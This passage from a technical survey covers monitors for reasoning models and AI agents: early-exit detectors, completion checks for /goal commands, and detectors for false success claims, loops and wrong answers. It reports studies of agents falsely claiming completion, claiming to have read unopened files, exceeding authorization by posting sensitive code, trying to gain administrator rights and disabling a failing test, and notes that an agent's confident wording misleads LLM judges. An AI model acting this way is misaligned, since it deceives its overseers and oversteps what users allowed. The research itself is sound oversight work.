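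*Entropy After ‹/Think› for reasoning model early exit* (2025) describes a related method, EAT, that needs no trial answer. EAT appends the marker that normally ends the reasoning and measures the entropy of the next-token probabilities, which is low when one continuation dominates. It stops the reasoning when the entropy settles. EAT used 12% to 22% fewer tokens on two mathematics benchmarks without harming accuracy. The entropy can also come from a smaller model that reads the same text. The researchers used a 1.5-billion-parameter model to stop Llama 70B, and a 4-billion-parameter model running locally to stop Claude 3.7, whose token probabilities they could not see.

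### A second model as judge

FlashThink and TrimR use a separate model to judge whether the reasoning has finished. FlashThink (Jiang, Quan and colleagues, 2025) splits the reasoning into chunks at fixed delimiters. After each chunk, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reads the problem and the reasoning so far and decides whether they are enough to solve the problem. If it decides they are, the reasoning stops. Across four benchmarks, this shortened DeepSeek-R1's reasoning by 77%, while the average score went from 87.00 to 87.15. The reduction was smaller on harder material, at 64% on graduate-level science questions compared with 95% on MATH problems.

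FlashThink's judge can stop a model's reasoning before it reaches an answer, which is a looser test than whether the model has finished. In one published example, the model has to solve 2⁸ = 4ˣ, and the judge stops it after a paragraph that proposes writing both sides with the same base. The model then works out the solution in its visible reply, and the whole output is 137 tokens instead of 1,850. But the reported savings count only the reasoning, so they don't account for any work that moves into the reply or for the tokens the judge reads.

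*TrimR* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives its 7-billion-parameter judge an easier task, because the judge never has to assess whether an answer is right. The software splits the trace at words such as "Wait" and passes on only the last few sentences of each segment, where answers usually appear. Using the single-pass design, the judge answers two yes/no questions: whether the sentences contain an answer, and whether that answer is equivalent to the previous one. After three equivalent answers in a row, the software inserts an instruction for the model to conclude. The judge was correct on about 88% of 684 pairs of segments that the researchers labelled by hand.

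TrimR also stops reasoning that isn't converging on an answer. If the model has used half its token budget and gone through 20 rounds without giving the same answer three times in a row, TrimR prompts it to answer from its reasoning so far. With both rules, TrimR cut tokens by 8% to 46% on three models, and accuracy fell by at most 1.7 points. On a fourth model, Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 74.6% to 69.6% in the larger of two runs. The rules rarely applied to that model on multiple-choice questions, because it went through the options one by one instead of stating an answer and re-checking it.

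### SOMA: a reminder first, then a takeover

The methods described so far end the reasoning the first time their condition holds. SOMA, which queries Jev roughly every 256 tokens, first gives the model a reminder. To detect overthinking, Jev scores the statement that the model already has its answer but keeps checking it "without naming any specific remaining concern", so a re-check with a stated reason should not count as overthinking. The statement stops being true once the model changes its behaviour, so later scores show whether an intervention worked.

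SOMA's running total *S* adds up the log-odds of each score *p*:

$$S \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; S + \ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

A score of 0.5 adds nothing to the total, 0.8 adds 1.39 and 0.2 subtracts 1.39. The first time the total rises above zero, SOMA inserts a reminder that the recent checks may add nothing new, then resets the total to zero so that only later evidence counts. If the total then reaches a threshold, SOMA ends the reasoning and gives the model 64 tokens to write its answer. If the total falls back to zero first, the next rise triggers a new reminder.

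Suppose the threshold is 1.5 and Jev returns scores of 0.6, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.8:

| Check | Score | Log-odds | Total | Action |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | +0.41 | 0.41 | Insert reminder, reset total to 0 |
| 2 | 0.7 | +0.85 | 0.85 | Continue |
| 3 | 0.4 | −0.41 | 0.44 | Continue |
| 4 | 0.8 | +1.39 | 1.83 | End the reasoning |

If the third score had been 0.2, the total would have dropped to zero, and the 0.8 would have produced a second reminder instead of a stop.

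For each model, Qian and colleagues tested candidate thresholds on 200 practice questions and chose the smallest of those that turned the fewest right answers wrong. This gave 1.5 for R1-Distill-Llama-8B but only 0.25 for Qwen3-8B. At 0.25, a single score of 0.57 after the reminder is enough to end the reasoning, so Qwen3-8B's behaviour can count as "persistent" after just one more check.

They then compared SOMA with three other methods on 2,117 questions from five benchmarks, four in mathematics and one in science. Token figures are changes relative to running the model alone.

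| Method | Qwen3-8B: accuracy | Tokens | R1-Distill-Llama-8B: accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No intervention | 91.0% | 4,232 | 84.4% | 3,386 |
| Fixed token limit | 90.4% | −8% | 84.6% | −5% |
| DEER | 88.1% | −54% | 78.1% | −26% |
| Dynasor | 91.4% | −6% | 85.0% | −13% |
| SOMA | 91.3% | −36% | 84.8% | −16% |

DEER saved the most but clearly lost accuracy, unlike in its original results. Dynasor preserved accuracy but saved little. SOMA came closest to achieving both large savings and preserved accuracy, at least on Qwen3-8B.

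The averages somewhat overstate SOMA's benefit. More than 60% of the questions come from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems on which SOMA cut Qwen3-8B's tokens by 42%. On the graduate-level science questions the cut was 17%, and on AIME problems R1-Distill-Llama-8B saved only 1%. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME rose from 66.7% to 73.3%, but the difference is four questions out of 60, with one attempt at each. The token counts also exclude everything Jev read, and the researchers did not measure elapsed time.

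Removing parts of the system on a subset of the questions showed what each contributed. Reminders without takeovers cut Qwen3-8B's tokens by 16%, compared with 42% for the full system. Takeovers without reminders cut them by 22%, because the calibration then settled on a much higher threshold. The version without reminders was also more accurate than the full system, at 94.1% against 92.5%, so part of the full system's extra saving may reduce accuracy. Pausing every 128 tokens raised the saving to 48% but took 1.5 to 2 times as many calls to Jev. Pausing every 512 tokens reduced the saving to 34%.

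In one published failure, R1-Distill-Llama-8B had to find the eighth term of a sequence. It simplified a fraction wrongly, got 81/625 and started to re-check its work. Jev scored the statement about overthinking at 0.62 and then 0.85, which was enough to trigger a takeover, and the model answered 81/625. When the researchers let the same run continue, the model found the error almost immediately and reached the correct answer, 243/625. Jev had described the text accurately, since the model already had an answer and was re-checking it without naming a concern. But Jev could not predict from the text that this check would succeed.

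### Questions without an answer

The same controller can monitor for a different problem if the developer changes the statement, the reminder and the takeover text. Qian and colleagues tried this on mathematics questions that lack necessary information or contradict themselves, where the right response is to decline to answer.

Reasoning models often detect that a question is unanswerable and still try to answer it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) studies two ways this happens. The model either invents the missing detail or circles around the problem until it runs out of tokens. When Liu and colleagues interrupted runs of the second kind and asked for an immediate answer, the model correctly declined at least once in more than half of them. A simple classifier on the hidden states could also separate answerable from unanswerable questions, with an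 accuracy above 80% for most models by the end of the reasoning. Liu and colleagues used such a classifier to trigger guidance towards declining. This raised the share of unanswerable questions that Qwen3-8B declined on SUM, a difficult test set, from 47% to 75%.

SOMA looks for the same conflict in the text by checking it against the statement that the reasoning has identified missing or contradictory information but continues toward a definite answer. One test question describes a 20-metre pole that someone cuts into "many" pieces, leaving it 30% shorter, and asks for the length of the longest piece. Without SOMA, R1-Distill-Llama-8B wrote "Wait" 694 times and reached the limit of 32,768 tokens without answering. With SOMA, a score of 0.75 triggered the reminder, but the model then assumed that "many" meant two. Further scores of 0.87 and 0.90 raised the total to 4.10, above the threshold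 of 3. SOMA then inserted a sentence saying that the problem could not be answered as stated, gave the answer as "I don't know" and left the model to write the reason. The model correctly identified the missing number of pieces, using 1,245 tokens in all.

On Qwen3-8B, SOMA raised correct abstentions from 70.5% to 87.2% of unanswerable questions and used 32% fewer tokens. False abstentions, where the model declines an answerable question, rose from 2.4% to 8.0%. On R1-Distill-Llama-8B, correct abstentions rose from 38.2% to 59.4% and false ones from 2.1% to 4.8%. The classifier of Liu and colleagues did better on that model, with 67.6% correct and 4.5% false abstentions, but it needs access to hidden states and must be trained for each model. Reminders alone made little difference in this setting, so nearly all of the gain came from takeovers.

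Half of the test questions were unanswerable, a far larger share than most users would ask. If 50 of 1,000 questions were unanswerable and Qwen3-8B's rates stayed the same, SOMA would add about 8 correct refusals and about 53 false ones. A monitor like this makes sense where unanswerable questions are common, or where a made-up answer does much more damage than a refusal.

One false refusal also shows a weakness in the running total. The question gave a polynomial that is divisible by *x* − 3 and asked what else it is divisible by. Qwen3-8B found the right factor, 3*x*² + 4, but its reasoning kept returning to the possibility that the question was missing a list of options. Five scores in a row were between 0.66 and 0.72. None was strong, but their log-odds added up to 4.15, just past the threshold of 4. Adding log-odds treats each score as separate evidence, but Jev reads up to 2,048 tokens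 at each check, most of which it already read at the previous one, so a single misleading passage can count several times.

### ROM: reading the end of the solution from hidden states

In text, a useful re-check and a useless one can look the same. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested in *ROM* whether the model's hidden states could be used to tell them apart. They located the end of the first correct solution in 61 responses and trained a simple classifier on the hidden states to distinguish the 20 tokens before that point from the 20 after it. The classifier was right 85.9% of the time, compared with 63.4% for one that used only the words.

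Another comparison is more relevant to SOMA's failure. Models end correct and incorrect solutions with similar phrases, yet the hidden-state classifier gave an average score of 0.80 after correct solutions and 0.36 after incorrect ones. On 725 solution endings, a hidden-state classifier trained to distinguish correct from incorrect solutions had an AUROC of 0.87, while one based on wording had 0.54. The hidden states therefore contain some information about correctness that a reader of the text does not have.

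To train the detector, Wang and colleagues took 284 responses to mathematics problems and had GPT-4o split each one into separate solution attempts and check every attempt. They labeled all tokens up to the end of the first correct attempt "efficient", including any incorrect attempts, because those are part of the way to the answer. They labeled all later tokens "overthinking". Moving the boundary to allow one re-check after the first correct solution made outputs 36.6% longer and raised accuracy by only 0.25 points.

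With these labels, a detector could score well by treating every second attempt as superfluous, because the first attempt was already correct in 273 of the 284 responses. Such a detector would stop the model just as it began to correct a mistake. The researchers therefore added artificial traces in which a correct attempt follows a wrong one, and labelled everything up to the end of the correct attempt as efficient. In a test on 15 natural traces in which the model had corrected itself, the detector stopped 10 before the first correct solution was complete when trained without the added examples, and 2 when trained with them. The improvement is large, but 15 traces are too few to give a dependable error rate.

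ROM's detector is larger than a minimal head, which uses a single weighted sum. It has 19 to 23 million weights, at most 0.25% of the number in the monitored model, and updates a memory at every token to combine information from the whole trace so far. A version without this memory rarely triggered. When the score first exceeds 0.5, ROM goes back to the nearest line break or sentence boundary, deletes what follows and adds a cue for the final answer. ROM has no reminder stage.

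Wang and colleagues tested ROM on five models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and five benchmarks, for a total of 25 settings. ROM shortened outputs by 28% to 77%, with an average of 45%. In 22 of the settings, accuracy was at least as high as the unmonitored model's. The researchers trained the detectors only on MATH500 problems, so the detectors had no training on the other four benchmarks, two of which include questions outside mathematics. Accuracy fell by 5 to 20 points when the researchers kept the same amount of reasoning but chose the stopping point without regard to content.

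An important limitation of the comparison is that all outputs, including those of the unmonitored models, were capped at 8,192 tokens. Under that cap, Qwen3-8B solved 27.0% of the AIME 2025 problems on its own and 27.3% with ROM. Qian and colleagues allowed the same model 32,768 tokens, and it solved 66.7% of the AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 combined, using 16,719 tokens on average. ROM therefore preserved accuracy on the hardest problems when the model often had too few tokens to finish, but it is unclear whether it would do so when the model had enough.

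ROM is also less suited to problems that the model cannot solve. Its training responses all contain a correct solution, and in seven of eight settings it triggered less often on problems that the unmonitored model never solved. TrimR's rule for reasoning without progress covers such problems, but it may end the reasoning too early. The SOMA and ROM papers do not compare the two methods directly.

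### Is a monitor better than a fixed limit?

The simplest alternative to detecting that reasoning has finished is to stop it after the same number of tokens on every question. Dong and colleagues compared such limits with a small trained classifier that uses trial answers and their probabilities to decide when to stop. They called a question lost if the model answered it correctly with full reasoning but not with early stopping. For each method, they chose the setting that used the least compute while keeping the share of lost questions below a target, as measured on practice questions from the same task.

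Over 15 combinations of model and task, the classifier saved 22.7% of tokens on average and the fixed limit saved 20.5%. Some individual differences were much larger, in both directions. With Qwen3-32B and at most 5% of questions lost, the fixed limit saved 33.6% on GSM8K and the classifier saved 17 points more. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, the classifier saved 14.3 points less than the limit. A monitor that beats unlimited reasoning may therefore still be no better than a fixed limit. In the SOMA comparison, a fixed limit saved only 5% to 8% on average, but Qian and colleagues used one limit per model for all five benchmarks, while Dong and colleagues set a separate limit for each combination of model and task. With Qwen3-8B, the limit in the SOMA comparison saved 32% on AIME and 1% on GSM8K.

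The settings also transfer poorly between tasks. When Dong and colleagues applied a policy tuned on one task to another, its losses exceeded the 5% target in 18 of 44 cases. Retuning it on the new task brought the losses below the target every time. An operator therefore needs questions with known answers from the actual workload, even for a method that requires no training.

For most workloads, nobody has measured how well early stopping works. The tests consist mainly of mathematics, where answers are short, easy to recognise in a trace and easy to check. Most of the monitored models have 8 to 32 billion parameters, although FlashThink was also tested on DeepSeek-R1, and *NeuReasoner* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) covers models of up to 70 billion. NeuReasoner uses small detectors on selected neurons to find calculation errors, loops and overthinking, and triggers a different response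 to each. It saved 20% to 63% of tokens, but developers first have to retrain the monitored model to respond to the triggers for errors and loops. Its tests include a programming benchmark, and DEER cut output by 65% on average on short programming tasks. In all these tests the model works alone on a question it receives in full at the start, whereas an agent gets new information with every tool call.

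## Detecting that an agent's task is finished

An agent's task is finished when, for example, the tests pass, the new reservation is in the database, or the agent has read every file on the user's list. These are facts about the agent's environment, but a monitor usually receives only a record of what the agent did and wrote. How well the monitor can detect completion depends largely on how much of the result appears in that record.

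### Writing a condition for /goal

The small model that evaluates a /goal condition in Claude Code receives only the conversation, so Anthropic advises developers to write conditions that the agent's own output can demonstrate. A good condition specifies a measurable end state, the check that proves it and anything that must not change. For example, a developer might require that all tests in test/auth pass, that the agent run the test command to show this, and that it not modify any other test file. If the condition were only that the login code should be robust, the evaluator would have little evidence except the agent's assessment of its own work.

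Even a real test result can mislead the evaluator if it is out of date. *PersonaCodeBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, distinguishes claims of completion from records of execution, and warns that results from an earlier revision may not hold for the delivered code. For example, an agent might run the tests, which pass, and then delete a function it thinks is unused. The transcript contains a passing test run, but it is from before the deletion. A condition can require a test run after the last edit, but the evaluator then also has to check the order of events.

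The condition should include constraints because an agent can complete a task in a way the user never allowed. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* that agents exceeded their authorization in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. In one run, the user asked for help with a compilation error. The agent reported the correct fix but had also posted sensitive code on a forum through the user's account. An evaluator that checked only for a correct fix would have returned "met". Trail of Bits' *How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet* (2026) recommends asking the agent before the run how a lazy model could satisfy the goal, then rewriting the goal to exclude those shortcuts.

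A developer can limit the length of a run by adding a clause such as "or stop after 20 turns". The evaluator also judges this clause from the conversation, relying on the agent's reports of its progress. If a background command is still running when a turn ends, Claude Code postpones the check.

The /goal command is a temporary form of a Stop hook, a check that Claude Code runs whenever the agent finishes a turn. Instead of asking a model, a permanent Stop hook can run a script that executes the tests and checks the results itself, so it does not depend on what the agent includes in the conversation. But a script can check only what a developer can express in code. For a migration, a script could confirm that the project compiles, but a model would still have to judge whether the new documentation covers every item in the design.

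### Agents that judge their own completion

OpenAI's Codex, another programming agent, also has a /goal command, but Codex itself decides when it has reached the goal. In OpenAI's *Prompting*, the goal text is described as both the starting prompt and the completion criteria. According to OpenAI's *Follow a goal*, Codex stops when "it's confident it has reached the stopping condition". Willison (2026), in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, describes the feature as mainly two prompts that the software inserts at the end of a turn, one for continuing and one for when the token budget runs out.

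According to *Goal Mode in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026), the continuation prompt requires the agent to turn the objective into concrete deliverables and match each requirement to evidence before it marks the goal as complete. Confidence is not sufficient evidence, and neither are passing tests if they do not cover every requirement in the objective.

Codex can open files and run commands during this audit, which Claude Code's evaluator cannot do. However, in Codex the model that did the work also decides whether it is good enough. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) recommends a second agent for code review because a reviewer with fresh context is less biased by the first agent's reasoning. The open-source bamboo_tools combines the two designs in *goal.rs*, where the agent declares completion through a tool modelled on Codex's and a separate evaluator checks the claim before the run stops.

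### Completion checks in coding agents

Anthropic's documentation gives no detection or false alarm rate for the /goal evaluator. *Done, But Still Working* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) has the closest measurement, from a study of agents that continue after their tests pass. The researchers replayed recorded programming runs and scored the code after each step with hidden tests, which showed what would have happened if the agent had stopped earlier.

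The researchers' main model was Qwen3.6-27B, which they ran mostly in mini-SWE-agent, a simple program that lets a model work on code through text commands. After its first passing test, the agent ran an average of 18 more commands, which accounted for 42% of the cost of those runs. In 80% to 87% of those runs, it then submitted the code it already had.

The agent was a poor judge of when to stop. When the researchers asked it at the first passing test whether to submit, it agreed in only 6% to 7% of 439 cases. When it chose to continue, its code already passed the hidden tests 61% to 72% of the time. Using a fresh copy of the same model as the judge saved 14.0% of the cost. A simple rule with no model, which stopped the agent once the tests had passed twice on unchanged code, saved 20.8% on the same runs.

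This supports using a separate judge rather than relying on the agent's own decision, but it also suggests trying a script first. The judge had 27 billion parameters, the same as the agent, so the experiment does not measure how well a small judge would do.

Stopping early can cost quality. Yang and colleagues break down the change in the share of solved tasks, Δ*Q*, into three factors:

$$\Delta Q = -\,r \cdot u \cdot \delta$$

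Here *r* is the share of runs that the rule stops, *u* is the share of those in which the agent would later have changed its code, and *δ* is the share of such changes that repair the code minus the share that break it. For example, if *r* is 0.8, *u* is 0.4 and *δ* is 0.08, stopping lowers the success rate by 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.08, or about 2.6 percentage points. An operator can measure *r* and *u* from ordinary runs, but measuring *δ* requires hidden tests.

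These factors explain why the same rule affected agents differently. With Qwen3.6-27B, the two-pass rule lowered the share of solved tasks by 0.3 points in mini-SWE-agent and by 2.8 points in SWE-agent, a more elaborate program in which the model changed its code after the stopping point four times as often. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, later changes broke more code than they repaired, so stopping early raised the share of solved tasks by 0.9 points. Four other models rarely ran the project's tests successfully, so the rule rarely triggered. In a replication on 386 new mini-SWE-agent runs, the rule reduced cost by 22.8% and lowered the share of solved tasks by 1.0 point, but the data could not rule out a loss of more than 2 points.

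Passing tests also do not prove that the code is correct. Hidden tests failed in about 30% of the runs where the agent's own tests passed. If the condition had required only that the agent's own tests pass, an evaluator that read every transcript correctly would still have returned "met" in all of these runs.

### False success in customer service

Advani studied false success, or false claims of completion, in tau2-bench, where agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Software compares the final state of the database with the correct one, so success does not depend on what the agent wrote. Eight model families produced 9,876 runs, 1,730 of which failed.

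Advani sorted the failures by searching the agent's closing message for set phrases. A failure counted as a false success if the message contained a claim such as "successfully" or "all set" and no admission such as "I cannot" or "transferring you to a human". It counted as an honest failure if the message contained only an admission, and the rest counted as ambiguous. In a sample of 200 false successes and honest failures, human labels matched 91.5% of the automatic ones.

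| Domain | Runs | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 44% | 21% |

The last three columns are shares of failed runs only. In the airline and retail domains, only the agent can change the database, whereas in telecom the simulated customer can check the state independently. Advani suggests that this check discourages false claims. But telecom is the only domain with this check and has only 15 false successes, so some other difference between the domains could be responsible.

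The share also varied between models, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview. The Qwen model tended to reason that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

A second dataset does not rely on phrases. In AppWorld, agents write code to operate simulated apps for email, payments and shopping, then record "success" or "fail" in a database. Agents reported success in 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs with such a record. Advani included only the two agent designs that sometimes reported failure, because the other two wrote "success" whenever they finished. Agents with the included designs reported success 2,014 times in all, so about 71% of their success reports were false. They used older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, and current agents may be more reliable.

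### Language model judges and word-frequency detectors

Advani then tested whether five language models could detect false successes in tau2-bench. The judges were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3-70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. In the simplest of five conditions, a judge read the whole transcript and said whether the agent had completed the task. In the others, Advani removed the closing message, removed everything the agent had written to the customer, added a checklist, or told the judge to go through the conversation turn by turn.

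The best combination, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without the closing message, had an AUROC of only 0.640. The other judges' best results were between 0.538 and 0.573. Giving Sonnet the benchmark's own task specification did not help (0.632).

The agents' wording influenced the judges. On a scale from 0 to 1, three judges gave failure scores 0.27 to 0.36 lower when the closing message claimed completion than when it admitted failure, whether or not the agent had succeeded. Sonnet's AUROC rose from 0.576 to 0.640 when the closing message was missing, which is consistent with the wording influencing its scores. Later tests show that surface cues also mislead monitors in other settings.

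The alternative detectors are much simpler. They count words and two-word phrases, give more weight to those that appear in few transcripts (a method called TF-IDF), and feed the counts into a small classifier. One version used logistic regression, which adds up weighted counts, and another used a set of decision trees. Advani also trained DeBERTa, a neural network with 184 million parameters that reads the text directly. Their AUROC on tau2-bench depended on how much the test runs differed from the training runs:

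| Test runs | Logistic regression | Decision trees | DeBERTa |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Random selection | 0.913 | 0.940 | 0.933 |
| New model family | 0.904 | 0.913 | 0.895 |
| New tasks | 0.849 | 0.825 | 0.827 |
| New domain (airline or retail) | 0.696 | 0.665 | 0.660 |

The detectors transferred well to new models but poorly to a new domain, where the vocabulary is different. Adding 50 labelled examples of each class from the new domain raised logistic regression's score to 0.79, and adding 100 raised it to 0.83. The decision trees got worse with the same examples. A check with the trees takes about one millisecond, compared with about four seconds for a call to a judge.

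### How fair is the comparison?

According to Advani, the detector finds four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge when both flag the same share of runs. With 10% of runs flagged, the detector found 72% of false successes and the judge found 13%. But the two were tested on different mixtures of runs. The judge's test set contained about 95 false successes and 105 true successes, so even a perfect judge flagging 10% of the runs (20 runs) could have found only 21% of the false successes. In the detector's test data, only about 7% of runs were false successes, so a perfect detector could have found all of them.

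The "four to eight times" figure therefore exaggerates the difference. The detector still leads on AUROC, which does not depend on the base rate, with 0.83 on new tasks against 0.64.

The detectors led partly because they were trained on labelled runs from the same domain, while the judges received no examples. In a new domain, the logistic regression detector scored 0.70, not far above Sonnet.

The labels may also favour the detectors. By Advani's definition, every false success contains a phrase that claims completion and none that admits failure. True successes can contain either, so wording alone helps to separate the two groups. The detectors probably do not merely reproduce the phrases used to define false successes, because removing the 30 most informative terms lowered the AUROC only from 0.940 to 0.939, and a detector that did not read the closing message still reached 0.924. However,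 the test without the 30 terms used randomly selected runs, with tasks shared between the training and test data, so the detector could also have learned which tasks agents usually fail.

On AppWorld, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.95 on new tasks and the best judge reached 0.54, but these figures are weak evidence of how well either detects false success. All the runs were failures, and the detector separated agents that reported success from those that reported failure, which an operator can read directly from the status field. The judges had to decide whether each task was complete. The correct answer was always no, so a judge that gave this answer with equal confidence every time would have scored 0.5.

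The judges date from 2024 and 2025, so the tau2-bench results do not establish a limit for current models. Judges of similar age did better in *MCAIR* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026), where agents met obstacles such as missing files and some reported success anyway. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 detected the false reports with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.84. These judges also received the agent's input and output files, which probably made the task easier.

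A classifier that combined the agent's hidden states from the first step, the last few steps and the final report did better still, at 0.91 to 0.93. When its score exceeded 0.5, Xu and colleagues' software sent the agent a request to check its evidence and revise its work or report. With a neutral prompt, this reduced the rate of false completion reports from 73.6% to 16.4% for Qwen3-8B and from 57.9% to 19.3% for Gemma3-12B. Prompting the agent to report failures honestly achieved much of this without a monitor, reducing the rates to 33.1% and 37.7%. Combining the honesty prompt with the monitor reduced them to 9.8% and 14.0%.

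### Claims about work the agent did not do

An agent can also misreport how much work it has done, whether or not the result is correct. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) call this overclaiming in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. A typical example is an agent that claims to have read a file it never opened. They gave twelve models five review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service, and all the files for each task fitted in the model's context window. They counted a file as covered if the agent had seen at least one line unique to it.

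Agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs, even by this lenient standard. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed full coverage, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. The combined share ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. Smyth and colleagues chose demanding tasks because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so the rates do not apply to agent work in general.

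The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed to have covered every file missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had covered every file.

A monitor should be able to detect overclaiming more easily than a missing database record, because the evidence is in the agent's own tool calls. A script can compare the list of files with those the agent opened. Trail of Bits built aicov, a tool that tracks which lines Codex has read, after noticing that Codex tended to skip parts of a codebase even when told to read all of it. A developer could have the agent print aicov's report, so that a /goal evaluator could check a number instead of a claim.

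The check is more complicated when the main agent delegates work to helper agents, called subagents. Some command-line programs store subagents' tool calls separately, so Smyth and colleagues had to merge the records before measuring coverage. A monitor given only the main conversation might flag files as unread when a subagent had read them. In a separate experiment with six models, requiring subagents increased the number of complete reviews, but 83% to 100% of the incomplete reviews did not disclose the gap.

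### Loops and dead ends

Some agents get stuck in a loop and never finish. The usual safeguard is a fixed limit on turns, time or money. According to *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026), the LangChain framework warns that disabling its iteration limit may cause infinite loops, and OpenAI's Agents SDK raises an error when a run exceeds its maximum number of turns. A fixed limit always ends the loop, but only after the agent has used up its allowance, and it also stops long productive runs.

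A program can detect simple loops sooner by looking for repeated actions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule that reports a loop at step *t* if two identical actions *a* occurred no more than *W* steps apart:

$$\text{loop} \iff \exists\, i < j \le t:\; \text{hash}(a_i) = \text{hash}(a_j) \;\text{ and }\; j - i \le W$$

The hash is a short code computed from the tool and its arguments, so identical calls have identical codes. With *W* = 5, an agent triggers the rule by running the tests, editing a file and running the tests again, which is normal in programming. Requiring several repeats, or the same test result each time, would avoid many of these false alarms. The guide also suggests checking whether the agent's state has changed in the last *k* steps. Similarly, Claude Code stops a /goal loop if the agent answers the evaluator for several turns without using a tool.

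These rules miss agents that keep trying different things with no prospect of success. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) placed twelve kinds of obstacle in programming tasks that were otherwise solvable. In one run, the source folder was read-only, and within five steps the agent had enough evidence that only a person could restore write access. It still kept going until the 80-step limit, retrying the edit, trying to gain administrator rights and disabling the failing test. Across eight models, 98.6% of runs that needed outside help produced enough evidence to show it, but 33.5% still used up their budget.

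Often the agents only needed a way to stop. When the researchers added a tool for requesting human help and instructions for using it, the share of runs that used up their budget fell from 34.0% to 6.7%. Qwen3-Coder-30B rarely used the tool, so Chen and colleagues gave it a rule-based monitor that checked for the pattern of evidence and then prompted the agent to review its remaining work. The share of tasks the agent solved after the researchers removed the obstacle rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. The monitor used no language model, but someone had to specify in advance what evidence to look for.

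A language model can look for less predictable kinds of stagnation. The research system *AutoSOTA* (2026) includes a monitor that tracks the phases of an agent's work and recognises patterns such as repeated attempts to install the same failing package. It can then tell the agent to try another method or report failure for that branch.

Khan and Khan (2026), in *The cognitive companion*, tested a simpler version. After every second step, a separate call to the agent's own model, Gemma 4 E4B, acted as the monitor. It read the last three steps and classified the agent as on track, looping, drifting or stuck. When the monitor detected a problem, it inserted guidance into the agent's context. The monitor reduced repetition by 52% to 62% on tasks prone to loops and added about 11% to the computation. On more structured tasks the effect was neutral or negative, and agents with 1 to 1.5 billion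 parameters did not improve even when the monitor intervened. The main comparison had only six tasks with three runs per condition. They also trained a classifier on the model's hidden states, which added no measurable computation and reached an AUROC of 0.84, but they had only 35 labelled examples.

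## Detecting that an answer is uncertain or wrong

A monitor can recognize a stuck agent by its failed actions, but a wrong answer can read exactly like a right one. The monitor therefore needs a signal that distinguishes wrong answers from right ones. Most of the available signals measure some form of uncertainty.

### Three meanings of uncertainty

An uncertainty score can describe the monitor, the monitored model or the answer. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses the example question "What is the target of Sotorasib?" Sotorasib is a cancer drug, and the correct answer is KRAS G12C, a mutant form of a protein. Suppose that a large model gives this answer with a probability of 0.98, while the small model monitoring it splits its probability almost evenly between G12C and another mutation, G12D. The monitor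 then gives the large model's answer a score of about 0.5, which reflects a gap in the monitor's own knowledge. The large model was right and almost certain, so escalating the case would waste money.

The chance of error at a given score is the share of wrong answers among those with similar scores. If 8 of 100 answers that this monitor scores near 0.5 are wrong, the chance of error is 8%. A developer can measure this only on answers already known to be right or wrong. The large model's confidence can also mislead, because a model that has learned the wrong mutation, G12D, may give it a probability of 0.98.

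| Signal | What it measures | Access needed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | The monitored model's uncertainty about its next words | Its token probabilities | Almost none |
| Disagreement between samples | The monitored model's uncertainty about its meaning | Text only | Several extra answers |
| Stand-in model | A small model's uncertainty about the question | The question, and the small model's probabilities | One short run of the small model |
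| Trained predictor | How often the monitored model fails on similar questions | Labelled answers | Labelling |
| Source check | Whether a document supports a claim | The answer and a source | Searches, and one check per claim |
| Hidden-state probe | Resemblance to labelled errors | A model's internals, and labelled answers | Labelling |
| Step-by-step check | A second model's judgment of each step | The reasoning trace | One call per step |

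### Token probabilities

The cheapest signal comes from the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens of its own answer. The software averages their logarithms over the *N* tokens:

$$\bar{\ell} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

Four tokens with probabilities of 0.90, 0.95, 0.40 and 0.90 have an average log-probability of −0.29. If the third token had a probability of 0.95 instead, the average would be −0.08. Averaging prevents long answers from scoring badly just because they are long, but it also hides isolated low-probability tokens. In a 100-token answer, the same 0.40 token would lower the average by less than 0.01.

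Nguyen (2026), in *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs*, tested this signal on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. It separated right from wrong answers modestly well, with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.71 on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with ten options, and 0.72 to 0.83 on the trivia questions of TriviaQA. It also improved a cascade only modestly. On MMLU-Pro, the small models averaged 35.8% accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 78.7%. Passing the 40% of answers that scored lowest on the signal to Sonnet raised accuracy to 55.8%. Passing on a random 40% would have given about 53%, so the signal added less than three percentage points.

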